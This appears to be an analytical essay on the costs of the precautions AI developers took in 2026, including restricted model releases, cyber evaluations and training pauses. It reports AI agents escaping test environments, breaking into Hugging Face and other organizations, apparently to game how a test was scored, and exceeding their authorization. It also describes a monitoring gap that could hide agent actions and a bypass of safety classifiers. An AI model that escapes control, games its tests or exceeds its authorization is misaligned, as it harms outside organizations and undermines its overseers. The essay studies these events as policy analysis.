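While Anthropic was finishing its rewrite, OpenAI again activated safeguards as a precaution. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, and for the first time treated a launch as High capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card acknowledges that OpenAI, as with ChatGPT agent in 2025, lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold.

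Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for ordinary programming from the start. According to Fortune, OpenAI held back full access through its API, the interface that lets other companies build the model into their own software and automate its use at scale. It also restricted the riskiest security work and set up a program to give vetted professionals more access. OpenAI gave up some API revenue for a time, and outside developers and security researchers bore part of the burden. This was a bigger sacrifice than a filter alone, but OpenAI could still sell the model to its own subscribers.

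Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity also called for safeguards against the model deceiving its makers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

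OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, it said that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to act independently over long periods, and that it had tried to clarify this in the system card. The explanation is possible, but the same card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks" involving research and tool use. That description does not prove a violation, because a model can work on a long task under supervision without having the autonomy OpenAI meant.

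The dispute shows a limit to OpenAI's precaution. OpenAI was uncertain whether the model was dangerous enough to count as High and chose the rating that required more safeguards, but it interpreted its own ambiguous rule in the way that required fewer.

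## From April 2026: models sold only to selected customers

On April 7, 2026, two months after OpenAI restricted part of the access to GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained, and said it would not put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to repair software and attackers could use it to break in, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start.

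### Access, price and policy

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

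Anthropic's decision to restrict sales "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, the company assessed four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that pursue aims of their own, and automated research. It judged the risk of catastrophe from these to be low. The policy did not cover cyberattacks, the danger that worried Anthropic most that spring. The company could have sold the model to everyone without breaking a promise, so its restraint is better evidence of caution than a safeguard its own rules required.

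The usual alternative, a filter, was not ready. Anthropic had classifiers that sorted cybersecurity requests into three groups: almost always harmful (such as building a computer worm), often harmful (such as writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw), and usually harmless (such as looking for flaws). On Mythos Preview, the classifiers only monitored requests, because the partners needed the model for these tasks. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block the first group and most of the second.

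In 2025, Anthropic narrowly avoided having to choose between launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet and finishing a safeguard first, because the model's test results were reassuring. Mythos Preview's test results were alarming, and Anthropic gave up its general launch.

### Firmer evidence than in 2025

The biological evidence on Mythos Preview was as ambiguous as it had been for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and applied its biology classifiers anyway. The evidence of cybersecurity risk was strong, and Anthropic responded by selling the model only to selected customers. A developer following the decision rule would have done the same. But the biology classifiers were finished and the cybersecurity classifiers were not, which would also have led to these choices.

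Cybersecurity tests are more convincing than the substitutes used in biology because testers can let a model carry out the attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

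The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once inside their networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a newer version had finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

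Anthropic ran its own tests on real software. It gave Mythos Preview crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. Nearly all of its successes relied on the same two flaws, but when Anthropic removed those, the model still did better than its predecessors. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version, so the result shows skill at writing exploits more than an immediate threat to Firefox users.

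An independent review supports part of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but Epoch AI noted that the organizations had also begun spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

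This evidence establishes that the model had the dangerous ability, but not how much damage a general release would have caused. Anthropic had been unable to say that Opus 4 had the dangerous ability it was concerned about, which involved biological weapons.

### What nine weeks of restriction cost

Anthropic sold no version of the model to the public until June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. Its business grew rapidly in the meantime. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the company's announcements, quotes a run rate of more than $30 billion on April 6 and a later statement that it had passed $47 billion in May.

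Despite this growth, withholding Mythos Preview may have cost Anthropic revenue. Nobody observed what the company would have earned if it had also sold that model. Sales of its older models were already climbing steeply, from a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in mid-February, so Anthropic could have lost a great deal of revenue and still reported a record. The run rate also reflects only recent sales. According to a Reuters Breakingviews source quoted by Willison, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. If a customer signed a long contract with a rival in May because it could not get the new model, the loss would hardly appear in that month's figure.

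The restriction's cost to Anthropic can be roughly estimated. If the company's annual run rate averaged $40 billion over the nine weeks, it took in about $6.9 billion. If a general release would have raised that by 10%, the restriction cost $690 million in revenue. Assuming inference takes half of revenue, the loss was about $345 million after the expense of running the model. That loss would be about $69 million if the increase were 2%, and about $860 million if it were 25%. Classifiers on everything Anthropic sold would have cost about $35 million over the same period at an overhead of 1%, and $138 million at 4%. If the increase were 10%, the restriction cost between two and a half and ten times as much as classifiers.

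The free usage was worth $100 million at list prices, little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue in April, and running the model for the partners would have cost the company less than that.

Anthropic also used the model itself. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive as they would be without AI, though the company thought this less than doubled the speed of its overall progress. The restriction therefore left Anthropic's researchers with a better tool than anyone outside the program could buy.

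Some of the burden fell on companies outside the program. Small software companies had to look for flaws in their own software with weaker models, while some of the world's largest companies used the strongest one. Businesses that wanted Mythos Preview for ordinary programming or research also had to wait, although their work posed no danger.

### Computing power, publicity and the chosen customers

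OpenAI gave investors a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a model of this size (Adepu, *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*). OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the prices give the claim some support. Digital Applied (2026) lists the public version that followed in June, Claude Fable 5, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says this is double the price of the Opus models. Mythos Preview was therefore five times as expensive as Opus, as one would expect of a model that takes a lot of computing power to run. Even in July, Anthropic let many subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after a week it charged them separately for the model.

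However, a chip shortage does not explain whom Anthropic chose. A company that was only short of chips could have sold the model to the highest bidders for any purpose. Anthropic picked organizations that look after important software, allowed them to use the model only for security work, and provided much of that use free of charge. Before the June release, it also doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which would not have relieved a chip shortage.

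Both explanations probably hold. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos Preview to the public in April, the loss estimated above is too high, because every chip used to run it would have been taken from another model that was earning money. The restriction would then be weaker evidence that the company was willing to give up revenue.

Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell is unusually effective advertising, and customers who read about Mythos Preview could buy Anthropic's other models the same day. Epoch AI's findings show that the claim had a factual basis, but it could still have worked as marketing. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* contrasts the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, which rested on a general worry, while Anthropic could name the attacks it feared. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for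 a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. A planned listing gave the company a reason to show its technical strength in April, and a stronger reason to have the model on sale by June.

Sales to the selected customers are very unlikely to have made the restriction profitable. The free usage came to about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 organizations. To add even 1% to Anthropic's April run rate, each would have had to spend about $6 million a year beyond that. Some could easily afford it, but the public market was far larger.

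### Release as Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released the model in two versions. It sold Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to everyone, and offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about hacking or sensitive biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Axios pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard sufficient.

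The filter was much stricter than those of 2025. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked many probably harmless requests so that a user who got slightly past the filter would still reach nothing dangerous. The company knew this would frustrate users. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, a condition it said carried "real costs for us with customers". The restriction had mainly cost Anthropic sales, whereas the filter put more of the burden on programmers whose harmless requests it blocked.

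### The government's order

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Digital Policy Alert records it as an export control that lasted from June 12 to June 30. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

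The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was defending its own product, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders cannot fully compare the two positions.

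Anthropic opposed the suspension, so it is not evidence of the company's caution. The suspension may have been expensive. Anthropic took in about $129 million a day at the May run rate, so if Fable 5 would have added 10%, 18 days without it cost about $230 million in revenue. The officials who ordered the suspension did not bear this loss, so *C* in the decision rule was small for them, and they could act on weaker evidence than a company that does bear the loss.

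Anthropic complained that the June order followed no transparent process, but it did not object to such powers in principle. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models after independent testing. He cited Mythos Preview as proof that AI had become important to national security.

To get the model back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but admitted that it would also block harmless programming requests more often. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defense. Anthropic considered the original flaw minor, so government pressure explains the stricter filter better than a new judgment of the danger does.

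### Astra and Argon

OpenAI restricted much less of its model. On September 1 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, as described in *Path to Astra* (2026). The same day, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would receive the full cyber functions. Two days later OpenAI began supplying Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Apart from the earlier pauses in Astra's development, OpenAI gave up mainly the sales that depended on the full cyber functions. Unlike Anthropic in April, it was also acting under a framework that required safeguards for a model at this level.

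Selecting customers protects against people who would misuse a model, but not against a model that exceeds its instructions. In September, The Next Web reported that AISI had tested an early version of Astra without its cyber classifiers (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked. A trustworthy customer with the unrestricted version would face the same problem. Anthropic had warned that Mythos Preview probably posed a greater risk of this kind than any of its earlier models, even though it misbehaved less often.

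Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and also limited who could use it at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). A limited launch is weak evidence of caution by itself, since a shortage of computing power could explain it equally well, as with Deep Think in 2025.

### Between a filter and withholding

The cost of restricted access depends on how much of the model the public can still buy.

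| Case | What the public could not use | Who decided | Likely cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 7 to June 9 | The whole model | Anthropic, with no rule requiring it | Close to that of withholding the model, unless computing power was short |
| Fable 5, from June 9 | Requests that the classifiers flagged | Anthropic | Close to that of a filter, with many false refusals |
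| Fable 5, June 12 to 30 | The whole model | The US government | That of a full withdrawal |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Advanced cyber functions | OpenAI, whose framework required safeguards | Somewhat more than that of a filter |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from September 30 | The whole model at first | Google | Dependent on how long the limits last |

For nine weeks, Anthropic earned little more from Mythos Preview than if it had not released the model at all. OpenAI restricted only Astra's hacking functions, which is closer to running a strict filter and exempting a few vetted users. Restricting Mythos Preview is therefore the more serious counterexample to the claim that developers take only cheap precautions, though the possible shortage of computing power weakens it.

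Restricting access also came to cost Anthropic less as it built a business selling to vetted customers. The company extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries and later let security teams and biologists apply through regular verification programs. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a successor at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price. Everyone else could buy the same underlying model with safeguards, sold as Fable 5.2, so the restriction no longer kept a whole model off the market.

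## July to October 2026: halted training and a cancelled release

Choosing customers carefully does not prevent a model from doing damage before it is released. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Between then and October, OpenAI halted part of its training twice and held back a new model, and Anthropic paused some of its work. OpenAI's response to an ambiguous test result in early August allows the closest comparison with the precautions of 2025.

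### The July break-in

From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. The agents had escaped from a controlled environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

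OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20. It then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code and reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, so the model can learn to get the reward by cheating, which may include breaking into systems it has no permission to use.

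OpenAI had used the same approach on a smaller scale that year. During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, staff noticed unwanted behavior that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. The company lost no sales because only employees were using the model.

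Both halts followed behavior that OpenAI had observed, so the company could expect the same trouble again if it changed nothing. The halts are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treats a danger it only suspects.

### The doubt about Astra

On the evening of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model on sale at the time, only High.

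Although Astra had played no part in the July attack, OpenAI paused all internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. These required isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, better protection for the weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and could interrupt risky actions. On August 18, much of the work on Astra was still paused while OpenAI moved it to environments that met the rules, starting with safety research.

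OpenAI compared the decision with June 2025, when it prepared safeguards for models approaching the High capability level in biology, and wrote that it was "applying the same principle". Its wording closely matched Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4. In 2025, developers responded to such doubt by adding filters and selling the model, but in August 2026 OpenAI stopped part of the development of its next flagship. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this was the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

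OpenAI's decision is therefore evidence against the claim that developers take only cheap precautions, although the comparison with 2025 is inexact. The wording was similar, but "cannot rule out" can describe a danger that is 3% likely or 60% likely, and OpenAI published no probability in August. The evidence of danger was probably stronger than in 2025. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. In case the answers had leaked into its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

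OpenAI could also resolve the doubt quickly, by letting Astra attack real software in a controlled setting and seeing whether it succeeded. Biological trials are slow, so a company that halted until it had an answer about biology might lose years rather than a few weeks. OpenAI's willingness to stop over hacking in 2026 therefore does not imply that it would have stopped over biology in 2025.

OpenAI's own framework also required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework's requirements for a Critical model begin during development, so doubt about whether a model had reached that level was bound to be more disruptive than doubt about whether it had reached High. OpenAI could have avoided the disruption by interpreting its early results more favorably, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. But it announced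 the stricter rules at the same time as it disclosed the doubt. Work that already met those rules could continue, and the company never halted development of Astra completely.

### What the doubt caused and what the incident caused

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In September, it attributed the pause to the July break-in. In the August disclosure, it had given both the break-in and the doubt about Astra as background, so readers could easily take the whole slowdown for a response to ambiguous evidence. In its summary of the break-in, however, OpenAI treated them as separate reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

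| Measure | Main cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet in research clusters | July incident | Some work resumed fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
| Pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | July incident | Two weeks |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Doubt about Astra | From August 7, with much of it still paused on August 18 |
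| Monitoring all use of tools by Astra, beyond training and testing | Doubt about Astra | From August 7, with no announced end |
| Holding back the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both | Until August 28 |

The hold on the largest run is hard to attribute to one cause. OpenAI intended the run to produce future versions of Astra. Before going ahead, it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended and a more secure training environment, and either reason might have justified some delay. The incident had exposed the weakness of the old environment, and the test results suggested that a model like Astra could exploit such weaknesses better than its predecessors.

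The ambiguous evidence alone therefore led OpenAI to pause part of the work on Astra and monitor the model more closely, and it probably delayed the release somewhat. This was still a larger sacrifice than any developer made after the ambiguous results of 2025. But the two-week pause, the longest halt in training that August with a stated length, followed a confirmed attack.

The incident also affected how OpenAI responded to the doubt. The company was already building isolated environments because of the break-in, so moving Astra into them took less extra work. It had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, but did not give the dates. If that pause was still under way on August 7, some of the work that the doubt would have halted had already stopped. OpenAI's agents had also just attacked five outside services, which gave the company an obvious reason to take a model that was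 better at hacking seriously. OpenAI might have accepted less disruption if the same test results had arrived in June.

Sam Altman gave a broader explanation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", which Axios took as a sign that Astra was not behaving as intended. By September 1, OpenAI was calling Astra its most aligned model. It had given its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. AISI's tests of an early version of Astra were less reassuring, which is a reason not to rely on this result alone.

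### Anthropic's narrower pause

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests dating back to April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately run the models without their normal cyber safeguards. In one case, an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. AISI separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which AISI had given it internet access on purpose.

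Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside organizations. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks, for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this work under new safeguards. Fortune (2026) described one that scans a model's actions as it works. If the model appears to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

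Anthropic's response was narrower than OpenAI's. In mid-August, it published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios remarked that the companies seemed to have swapped roles. The framework Anthropic had adopted in February did not require a pause in this situation either.

The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic cared less. Its incidents happened in tests with the usual protections switched off. Stopping those tests removed the immediate danger and cost little, because outside evaluations bring in no revenue. Pausing the training environments was a bigger sacrifice, since it could delay a model. Anthropic did that voluntarily, but only after its models had done harm, and it had no reason to expect a long pause.

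### The September halt

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28. On September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and halted much more than it had in August. It stopped reinforcement learning on its most capable models and barred its staff from using them. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* also links the halt to earlier episodes in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization.

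OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It described these safeguards on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had moved training and testing into offline environments and then ordered teams of agents to try to break out. According to the report, as quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on October 1, 11 days after the halt began. OpenAI did not mention restarting pretraining, which needs no tools or internet access and may have continued throughout the halt.

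The agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and informed the makers of the software. It did not find a route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest standard, because routes that are difficult to find could still exist. The search lasted less than two weeks and turned up several new flaws, so more probably remain.

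Outside reviewers also had reason to doubt the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs. A more cautious company might have waited for that verification.

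The September incident did much less damage than the July attack but led to a broader halt. This is reasonable if the incident is treated as a test of OpenAI's repairs. The company had spent August isolating its training systems, but a model found a way out 23 days after the largest run restarted, so another escape must have looked more likely than it had in August. A developer with a fixed limit on the disruption it would accept for safety would have been less likely to stop more of its work the second time. OpenAI accepted more disruption as the evidence got worse, which is the right response under the decision rule.

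OpenAI could have made the same decision out of fear of the consequences for the company. By then it was reviewing its agents' past activity, which eventually led it to inform more than 100 organizations of unauthorized actions. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) recounts that employees had resigned and former researchers had issued public warnings. Another attack like the one in July could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, and might have disrupted the stock market listing that Axios expected. Even executives who thought only of the company could have decided it was worth losing eleven days of training to avoid that.

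### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, while training was still halted, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched that month. It had planned to release Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against unauthorized behavior.

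Beaumont says OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and he calls the decision a delay rather than a cancellation. He does not say who made the decision, though the chief executive or his delegate has the final say on releases at OpenAI.

This decision differs from the halts in July and September because GPT-6.1 Astra had not, as far as OpenAI disclosed, done any harm outside a test. The evidence was a pattern of behavior in the laboratory, and nobody could know how often customers would encounter it or how much damage it would do. OpenAI had launched the first Astra with monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. Releasing the new model behind the same monitors would have been cheaper, and developers had done much the same in 2025 when they released models they had doubts about behind classifiers, but OpenAI chose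 not to.

Caution is one explanation, since the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring were a good reason not to rely on it to control a badly behaved model, and OpenAI had written on September 1 that monitors "cannot replace good alignment". But the model may also have been a worse product. When the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the work continues, while in the API the task ends. A model that often oversteps its instructions would cause more of these interruptions and annoy customers even if it never caused serious harm.

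Several circumstances limited OpenAI's loss. The original Astra remained on sale, so the company gave up only what an improved version would have added. It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, at about a fifth of Astra's cost, which gave customers something new to buy. OpenAI could reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's pretrained base model and repeat only the later stages of training. By comparison, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, it gave up sales of a model far ahead of anything else it offered.

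Publicity does not clearly explain the decision. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day to discuss AI safety, and holding back a model made OpenAI look responsible. But Altman was also due to speak at the company's annual developer conference that same day, which would have been an ideal occasion to present a new flagship model.

### What the halts cost

OpenAI gave no dollar figure for the halts. The two-week pause and the 11-day halt together lasted 25 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1, or about a third. They did not cover exactly the same work, and smaller training runs continued during the first. OpenAI stressed in August that it had not paused all research, all training or its products. The largest planned run was on hold for at least the ten days from August 18 to 28. If OpenAI would otherwise have started that run right after July 20, the delay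 was as long as 39 days.

If the machines had sat idle for all 25 days of the two halts, OpenAI would have wasted about $68 million for every $1 billion a year it pays for them. They were probably in use for some of that time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety, and that work included expanding its monitoring. At OpenAI's estimate of 20%, a year of monitoring uses as much computing power as a halt nearly three times as long as the two combined would free. The permanent safeguards may therefore cost more than the halts, which received most of the attention.

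OpenAI could also have used spare capacity to serve customers. Siddiqui reports that by September 11, demand for Astra was so heavy that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. If Astra could run on the machines that OpenAI later withdrew from training, the September halt freed capacity when customers wanted more of it. The shortage also reduces the likely loss from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI could not fully meet demand for the version it already had.

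OpenAI's revenue allows a rough estimate of what the delay to the first Astra cost. The Business Times reported in August that the company's annual run rate had passed $40 billion, or about $110 million a day. Astra began reaching customers on September 3, 27 days after OpenAI announced its doubt. If Astra would have added 10% to revenue, as assumed earlier for Mythos Preview, each day of delay cost $11 million. A two-week delay would have cost about $150 million, and the full 27 days about $300 million. Under this assumption, $300 million is an upper limit, because OpenAI was unlikely to launch a model on the day it finished an early round of tests. Anthropic's nine-week restriction cost an estimated $690 million on the same assumption.

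These losses are closer to the cost of a filter than to the $5 billion cost of the halt in the worked example. Suppose a two-week delay costs $150 million and lets OpenAI install safeguards that prevent a tenth of the remaining $50 billion loss. The delay is then worthwhile if the danger is more than 3% likely. A company could therefore stop for two weeks on ambiguous evidence and still refuse to halt for a year. By August, OpenAI knew it could probably end the pause within weeks, because it was building the new environments itself and could decide when they were good enough.

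OpenAI also lost sales by restricting Astra's hacking functions, because it was courting customers who wanted to use them for defense. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw such sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The restriction also hurt businesses without full access.

OpenAI's total sales kept growing during this period. One report based on unnamed sources put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion by the end of September. Customers were paying for models that OpenAI had trained earlier, so this growth doesn't prove that the halts were cheap. A halt in training reduces revenue only if it makes the next model late or worse.

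### The rivals that carried on

None of these halts depended on a competitor doing the same. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would need common safety standards, but that OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime. PYMNTS's headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies. Anthropic kept most of its training running through the summer, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, the day before OpenAI resumed work. According to Siddiqui, Altman discussed with employees in September whether rival developers might agree to a voluntary pause, though such an agreement would have been difficult to reach. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI later claimed the September halt had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

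In February, Anthropic argued against pausing alone because rivals would carry on anyway. That argument hardly applies to models that escape during training. If OpenAI stops training a model that attacks other companies, those attacks stop, whatever Google or Meta does. OpenAI's halts therefore achieved more than a unilateral pause over biological weapons would, because someone who wanted help with a weapon could use a rival's model.

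OpenAI also had more to lose from an escape than from most other dangers. Investigators could trace an attack to its computers, as they did in July, and the victims could sue. In the decision rule, the share *s* of the harm that OpenAI counted as its own would therefore have been high even if it cared little about strangers. Its halts after the July and September incidents show that it would stop training over a danger for which it could be held responsible. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to dangers that would mainly harm other people, or that nobody could trace to it.

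## November 2026: a training delay without an incident

OpenAI halted training in the summer and autumn of 2026 after its models escaped from controlled environments. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model, although it said no accident had occurred. The company had gone public 11 days earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps and proposed legislation that would require every frontier developer to take similar ones.

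### What stopped and what carried on

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, which had already given up dozens of people in the preceding months. Anthropic was also setting up new computing systems that would make the weights harder to steal, according to Scripps News.

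Amodei disclosed two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling such delays "costly".

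Under the fourth measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

Most of Anthropic's business continued as before. Customers could still buy all of its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had released on November 9. Its researchers kept running smaller experiments, and Amodei expected this work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

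Anthropic will judge whether its own progress is satisfactory. According to Axios, when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August, it set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. If Anthropic published similar criteria for the January decision, outsiders could check that decision.

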